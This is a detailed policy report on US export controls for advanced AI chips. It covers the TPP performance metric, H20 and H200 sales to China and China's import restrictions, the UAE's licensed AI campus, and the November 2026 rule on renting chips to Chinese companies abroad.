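An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives about the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips on a common scale even when their makers advertise speeds at different bit lengths. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. TPP excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, while Britain's "AI exaFLOPS" include it.

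Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. With this limit alone, a buyer could have assembled a powerful machine from many small chips that each fell below it. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling a middle group of less powerful chips.

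Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just outside the middle group, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for slower chips. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good for inference despite its slow arithmetic. TPP doesn't measure memory, and this omission mattered more as demand for inference grew.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Position on sales to China |
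|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 | Sold freely until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 900 | Sold freely until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | About 40,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |

### From the H20 to the H200

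In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Three months later it assured the company that sales could resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The deal raised little money because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

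President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025 and said afterwards that they had discussed chip purchases, but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

This was a much larger concession than allowing the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 has the same calculating speed as an H100 and faster memory. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, explained the government's decision in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*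 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

### How the January 2026 rule works

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moves some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change does not guarantee that BIS will approve any sale.

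To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fit within these limits, while a Blackwell chip has nearly twice the permitted TPP. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This requirement prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip for China that falls just below the limits, as it did with the H20 under earlier limits.

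The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order and that factories will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for the US market. A product's exports to China and Macau, measured by combined TPP, may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States since the product first went on sale. For a single chip model, this limits the number of units, so if American customers had received 2 million H200s, China and Macau together could receive up to 1 million.

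Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the cap would allow just under 1 million H200s, which together would have about the same peak speed as Colossus 2. The cap depends on cumulative US sales, and American companies now mostly want newer chips, so it is unlikely to rise much.

The conditions also bar military users, intelligence users and weapons programmes from receiving the chips or using them over a network. The exporter must tell BIS how the buyer screens its customers and protects the building that houses the chips. It must also list any remote users based in, or controlled from, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A buyer that rents out its chips must agree not to pass the parameters of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS gives permission.

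Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm their specifications through tests on US soil. The laboratory may test a sample from each shipment, and it cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale.

The testing requirement also allows the US government to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips into the United States for testing before exporting them to China. The day after BIS released the rule, a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on these imports. The tariff is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the exemptions, including chips for US data centres, research, repairs and start-ups.

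The tariff applies only to chips in two narrow performance ranges. The first, a TPP of 14,000–17,500 with a memory speed of 4,500–5,000 GB/s, covers the H200. The second, a TPP of 20,800–21,100 with a memory speed of 5,800–6,200 GB/s, covers the MI325X. An H100 would be slow enough for case-by-case review but would not be subject to the tariff, because its memory speed is only 3,350 GB/s.

The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the easier treatment covers only exports from the United States. A presumption of denial still applies to sending an H200 directly from Taiwan to China, or selling one to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

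Tang and Tran doubt that the US government can enforce the conditions on buyers. After a chip reaches China, its owner can move it or let a front company use it, and American inspectors have little power there. China also encourages civilian companies to share technology with its armed forces, which makes it hard to say who counts as a military user. Mayer Brown reports that the 2026 budget set aside at least $10 million for BIS to enforce its limits on who may use advanced chips and for what. That is little compared with the sales, which reached billions of dollars in a single quarter.

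Members of Congress from both parties were sceptical of the policy from the start. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require BIS to notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for China, much as the government does with arms sales. Another, the GAIN AI Act, would require chip companies to serve American buyers first, an idea BIS partly adopted in its supply conditions.

### What reached China in 2026

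The Chinese government responded before Nvidia had sold any H200s to China. In January, officials reportedly told companies not to buy the chips unless they had to, and customs temporarily stopped clearing them. Covington reports that the exceptions included universities and other research institutions. Tang and Tran describe reports that the government approved some purchases on condition that companies also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

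By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

The Chinese government relaxed its position slightly in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November, several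 large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia could ship chips to Hong Kong under the same licences because US export rules treat it as part of China. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. Sastry and colleagues give a figure of 25 MW for 20,000 H100s, and an H200 needs about as much power as an H100. At that rate, the stockpile would need 750 MW, nearly as much as San Diego uses.

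Nvidia's reported sales to China seem too low for a stockpile of that size. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000–30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. The estimate comes from two unnamed people, so Nvidia's accounts are firmer evidence of how much it sold.

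On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive and the main advocate of selling to China, had resigned the week before. He returned within days of her announcement.

| Measure of H200 supply | Number of chips |
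|---|---|
| Maximum under the US volume cap | Just under 1 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 (reported) |
| Maximum that China might admit | Under 200,000 (reported) |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 80,000–96,000 (from revenue, at an assumed price) |

### Have the controls worked?

China has a small share of the world's AI compute for an economy of its size. Epoch AI estimates the share at about 10%, which would have been about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding all the H200s that the US allows China to buy would have increased that total by about 60%, while adding only the 200,000 that China might let in would have increased it by about 12%. These figures are rough, and they omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

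Chinese factories have not filled the gap. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, which suggests a larger number. Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely because the company does not publish it. Tang and Tran's comparison implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026.

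The limits on equipment are probably an important reason. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese manufacturers have to print fine features with older equipment in more steps, which tends to raise costs and spoil more chips. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. Huawei's chips are also less efficient. Its data centre at Horinger does about 40% as much computation per watt as Colossus 2.

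Chinese developers have complained of shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. Market prices are better evidence of a shortage, since buyers have no reason to overpay for chips they don't need. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. A source cited by AsiaOne said this was roughly three times the price a year earlier.

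The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that, since 2023, Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the abilities of the best American ones, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Seven months is a short lag for a country with about a seventh of America's compute, and it is consistent with the argument that followers need less compute than leaders.

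None of this evidence isolates the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how much compute China would have had without them. American companies were spending far more on AI than Chinese ones, so the United States would probably have had more compute anyway. The controls also take years to have their full effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could sell freely in China until late 2023, and Chinese companies have added to their supplies by smuggling chips and renting them in other countries.

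The price of H200 servers tripled in a year when the United States relaxed its limits on the chip. Demand for AI was growing, and Chinese officials were keeping most of the licensed chips out of the mainland. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were indeed in storage in Hong Kong, then by the autumn Chinese import policy was contributing more to the H200 shortage than American export policy was. American controls remain the main obstacle to obtaining Blackwell chips, which the United States still refuses to license.

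The lag between Chinese and US models reflects differences in money, talent, data and access to other companies' research, as well as in chips. A constant lag could mean that the export controls had no effect, or that they kept China from catching up.

### The case for tight controls

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both called for keeping advanced chips from China. Warren's main concern was that the Chinese military could use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott described a race for AI that the country must not lose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China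 Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had less compute.

Chinese companies want far more chips than they can get, so selling them H200s helps them compete in commercial AI, at least in the short run. Tang and Tran reach the same conclusion.

Much less is known about the controls' effect on China's military, because the public evidence from 2026 is about internet companies. Many military uses of AI, such as recognising objects in images, need only a small fraction of the compute that a frontier model does, so an army can use older or domestic chips for them. The controls are more likely to matter if armed forces come to depend on the most capable general models.

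### The case for selling

Huang argues that bans protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and give them a guaranteed market in which to improve. In ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he warns against ceding "AI infrastructure leadership to China" and says that sales should continue within limits set for national security. Nvidia would profit from these sales. Huang has described China as a $50 billion market that was "effectively closed" to American companies.

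The controls have surely helped Huawei find customers, since companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had to look elsewhere. But China's push for self-reliance began before the controls. The government was setting targets for domestic chip production years before 2022, and it still favoured Chinese suppliers in 2026, after the United States had relaxed its rules. The 70:30 purchasing condition and the instruction to use domestic chips for inference suggest that Huawei would have had a protected market even without the controls.

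The limits cost Nvidia less than the $50 billion figure implies. Its licensed sales in the autumn quarter ran at $9.6 billion a year, and the Chinese government caused much of the shortfall in 2026. Nvidia can also sell other customers many of the chips it cannot send to China, because demand for its newer products exceeds what its suppliers can make.

Supporters of limited sales also argue that China will stay dependent on American technology if it can buy good but not the best American chips, mostly because of software. Engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips have to adapt them for Huawei's, so the more they have written, the more work it takes to switch. If Chinese companies keep using Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers to help it find and fix problems, and the United States can still threaten to withhold chips that China values.

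Chinese companies seem to prefer Nvidia. Besides paying high prices for H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export controls, according to AsiaOne. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. If each card had a TPP just below 4,800, together they would have the raw speed of about 900,000 H100s. They would be less useful for training large models because they lack the H200's fast memory and fast links between chips.

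The Chinese government, rather than the companies, has the final say. It seems willing to use H200s to relieve a shortage while domestic production grows, and Tang and Tran also think the chips may serve as a stopgap. They find no sign that the offer of H200s has changed China's plans for self-reliance. The conditions of sale may even strengthen those plans. To get a licence, Nvidia must tell the US government who will use the chips remotely and how the buyer guards its building. Chinese officials have good reason to keep these details from a rival.

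## Buying chips under a US licence: the United Arab Emirates campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has money, energy and land for data centres but makes no AI chips, so it buys them from American companies. It is a US military partner, but American officials have worried about its companies' dealings with China. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips there. The US government first tried to set how many chips the country may have through a worldwide formula, which companies never had to follow, and now does so through a deal with the UAE government.

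### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, days before leaving office. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes the framework's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving large clusters to countries and companies that accept security conditions. The framework sorted countries into three tiers.

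| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No limit on numbers |
| 2 | Most of the world, including the UAE, India, Israel and Poland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

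The second tier's cap was less than a twentieth of what Colossus 2 has today, but the exceptions were generous. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count towards the cap. Data-centre operators could also apply for trusted status if they met standards for guarding buildings, securing networks and screening customers. A trusted company based in a first-tier country could build almost anywhere outside the third tier if it kept at least 75% of its AI compute in the first tier and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A trusted company from the second tier could install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

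The formula would therefore have kept most of the largest clusters in the United States and close allies, and put most of the rest under operators the US government had vetted. American companies objected that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Allies objected to the ranking, which put only ten of the 27 EU members in the first tier even though goods move freely within the EU.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Kharon, a firm that researches trade risks, companies would have had to comply 48 hours later. BIS called the requirements burdensome. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries. However, BIS left the old rule formally in place for another eighteen months.

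That left its legal status unclear. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, ruled on the matter in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury explains that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule under that act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and BIS had not done so. BIS finally repealed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, including a control on exporting the parameters of advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it kept an exception for chip manufacturing and its claim to authority over foreign-made chips worldwide. (The same document restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad.)

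After the decision not to enforce, BIS stopped requiring licences for most second-tier countries. It still required them for the UAE, because the UAE was on an older list of countries that raised concerns about missile technology.

### The May 2025 agreement

Two days after BIS shelved the rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile campus powered by nuclear, solar and gas. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. The plan reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which could serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 km of the campus.

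Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Its partners in the first phase of the campus, called Stargate UAE, are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. This phase is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) points out that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

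In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, prevent the chips from being diverted and tighten checks on who uses them. It also promised to invest in American data centres on a matching scale.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The figure came from unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the size of the campus. If the campus used as much power per chip as Colossus 2, its five gigawatts would supply 1.7 to 2.3 million chips, depending on whether that total includes cooling. That is three to five years of the reported quota and far more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single Emirati company.

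### What the United States has approved

The US approved licences more slowly than the announcement implied. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, and that new licences let it add the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s.

G42 received its approval on 19 November 2025, six months after the presidents' announcement. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". If the figure counts single GPUs, that is about 88,000 H100-equivalents, and about a third of G42's reported share for one year. At Colossus 2's rate of power use, the chips would draw about 75 MW, so this licence alone could not fill the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

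G42 meets the conditions through what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls on its data centres. The company's announcement, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, describes the controls as approved under Commerce Department guidelines. By March 2026 the State Department called the system "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

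In July 2026 the United States went from licensing individual purchases to approving a list of buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who may now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
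- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else still needs a licence or a place on the list. The Commerce Secretary decides on applications for the list within 30 days and must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Being on the list doesn't lift separate bans on particular users and uses, such as weapons programmes.

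The change had as much to do with war as with AI. The United States and Israel had been fighting Iran since February. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for the American campaign and also announces looser controls on military goods, satellites and drones. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

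G42's permission is the least secure of the three. After April 2027, G42 must apply again unless it has become an American company. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web. The Next Web argues that export control now depends on who owns the buyer.

### What is running

Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and the first 200 MW were due in 2026. On 26 October, that capacity was still only expected, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). It would be 4% of the planned five gigawatts. Microsoft's older chips are the clearest example of American AI hardware already in use in the country.

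Saudi Arabia's programme has a similar gap. Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, received the same approval as G42 for up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents. It plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and says it is on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its latest deal with Nvidia is for up to 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the deal at about 27,000 GPUs, with the first due in late 2026. Humain does have some AMD chips serving customers, as its partners announced in TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

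| | UAE | Saudi Arabia (Humain) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term plan | 5 GW | More than 6 GW |
| Next stage | 200 MW, expected in 2026 | Up to 84 MW with Nvidia, from late 2026 |
| November 2025 approval | G42: up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents |
| Reported in use | Microsoft's chips | AMD systems |

The July 2026 rule applies only to the UAE. Humain has many of the same suppliers, and Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon, AMD, Cisco and xAI among its partners. But the UAE has gone further in turning its political ties into standing permission to buy chips.

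### What each side gained

The main gain for the UAE is access to far more compute than public programmes elsewhere have bought. G42's November approval alone covers about fourteen times the capacity of Britain's two research machines. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to sell AI services abroad, which would give the UAE a new export besides oil.

American companies gain customers, sites and capital. Servers and networks for 35,000 chips would cost about $2 billion at the rate Epoch AI assumes for data centres. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI has signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, and funds in the region are reportedly discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round. The US government gets investment at home and a say over how the UAE runs its data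 centres. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the approvals as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy".

President Trump's family also has a financial connection with one of the beneficiaries. The July rule provides for favourable review of chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. The issuer of such a currency normally keeps the interest on the dollars that back it, and $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year at 4%. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The connection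 does not show that the payment influenced the rule, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials judged the exports on security grounds alone, especially when licences are negotiated privately.

### Do the deals tie partners to American technology?

Supporters of the deals argue that a country which builds its AI industry on American chips will stay aligned with the United States. G42's behaviour supports this argument. The company removed Huawei equipment in 2024 to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to US specifications into its data centres. It has also considered selling a majority of itself to keep a supplier, which few foreign companies would do.

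But the UAE made these concessions while the United States was rationing chips, and they show the power of a licence that can lapse. They are weaker evidence of whether the UAE would stay loyal once it had the hardware. It has also given up little so far by turning away from Chinese chips, since Huawei can't make enough to meet demand in China. Its loyalty would be tested more seriously if Huawei had millions of good chips to export.

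The United States would keep some influence after delivery, because a campus that could not buy newer chips would soon fall behind. But if it used that influence, American companies would lose sales and sites, and the UAE could hold back the investment it has promised. The two countries will depend more on each other as the campus grows.

### Are the chips safe there?

Critics fear that the deals put strategic machines where the United States cannot protect them or control their use. Smuggling chips out of a large campus would be difficult, because each rack weighs more than a tonne and inspectors can count them. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Monitoring how the chips are used is harder. A Chinese company could use them remotely through an intermediary, and catching this depends on customer checks and monitoring that G42 itself runs. Most of the public evidence that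 these safeguards work comes from G42 and the two governments, all of which want the agreement to succeed.

The UAE government controls the land, the electricity and the police, and its national security adviser controls the main operator. American companies have day-to-day control of the machines because most of the capacity is reserved for them, but the UAE could still cut the power or seize the site in a serious dispute. Nothing suggests that it plans to, and doing so would end its supply of chips.

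Iran has caused the worst damage so far. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and came under attack during the war.

Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the plans. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country, with some buildings underground or inside mountains. G42 maintains that work is progressing as planned. Spreading the chips out would make it harder for one attack to destroy them all. It would also give inspectors more buildings to visit, and satellite images would show much less of the buildings inside mountains.

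## Renting chips from abroad: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

A company can rent AI chips in a data centre, send in its data and programs over the internet, and download the trained model. Until November 2026, US export rules dealt mainly with where chips went and who received them, so a Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could usually rent them from a company in Malaysia or Singapore without anyone needing a US licence.

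BIS knowingly created this gap long before large AI models existed. In January 2009 it advised that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it reaffirmed the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The hardware stays where it is, and the customer receives only results. Tang and Tran describe cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

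McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Megaspeed's chip deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China itself. Renting to Chinese customers would have been legal in most cases, unlike sending them the chips without a licence.

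### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would also have required the companies and resellers to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department did not finish the rule before President Biden left office, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that the reporting requirement was based on. The identity checks are based on an older order, but they appear to remain a proposal.

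The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS authority to control foreigners' use of American chips through the internet or a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, but the bill has not become law.

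BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 concerned the overseas branches of Chinese companies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, even if the chips go elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS had to confirm this because its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left the older requirement in doubt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* notes that the guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. The requirement remains in force, but it applies to companies that receive chips, not to those that only rent them.

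### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an "interim final rule", it is binding during the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) puts a condition on the chips rather than simply declaring that renting is an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau ("restricted companies" below).

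Morrison Foerster gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

About 300 Blackwell chips, or a little over four of Nvidia's standard racks, have the same combined TPP. This is a lot of compute for most purposes. The largest grant on Britain's public machines is equivalent to about 160 chips for a year. But 760 chips would have taken nearly five months to train DeepSeek's V3 and about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. A restricted company can therefore rent enough compute for research and smaller models without a licence, but not enough to compete with the leading developers.

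BIS will judge applications case by case. On paper this is milder than the presumption of denial it applies when a Chinese company wants to buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre abroad. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows each user.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them over a network. For example, an operator that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer at each of two sites provides 7.9 million TPP per site, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve restricted companies from the rest.

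Separation would make it harder to train one large model across the sites, the use the government most wants to prevent. It would limit inference much less, because copies of a finished model can answer users from many small sites that never exchange data.

### Chips already abroad

If an operator starts renting its chips to restricted companies, even years after buying them, the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export, or if a foreign manufacturer has built the chips into its own servers. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this rule does not.

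Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is stronger against a growing cloud company that needs Nvidia's next chips than against an operator that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a separate 30-day allowance.

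The rule covers chips sent or transferred abroad, so it appears not to apply when a Chinese company rents chips located in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would bring at least some of those rentals under BIS's authority.

### The licence requirement for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there are more likely to end up with someone other than the intended recipient. All five countries were in the second tier of the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

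Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. They are not exempt from the limit on serving restricted companies. For example, an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence for its American and Malaysian customers, but it needs a licence to give a Chinese developer more than 12 million TPP.

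The table applies the old and new requirements to some invented cases.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys H100s for its own data centre in Germany | Yes, since November 2023 |
| A German company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer | No (7.9 million TPP) |
| The German company increases this to 1,000 H100s | Yes (15.8 million TPP) |
| A Chinese retailer runs its recommender system on 1,000 H100s in Germany | No, recommender systems are exempt |
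| A Malaysian company buys H100s to serve local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company sends H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia to serve local customers | No, but the exporter must file monthly reports |

### What operators must know about their customers

Before the rule, a data-centre operator could rent chips to any customer not under sanctions, except for a few prohibited uses. It now has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, since a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in the Cayman Islands and a headquarters in Shenzhen. The rule also covers "indirect" access, so an operator that sells capacity to a reseller has to ask who the reseller's customers are.

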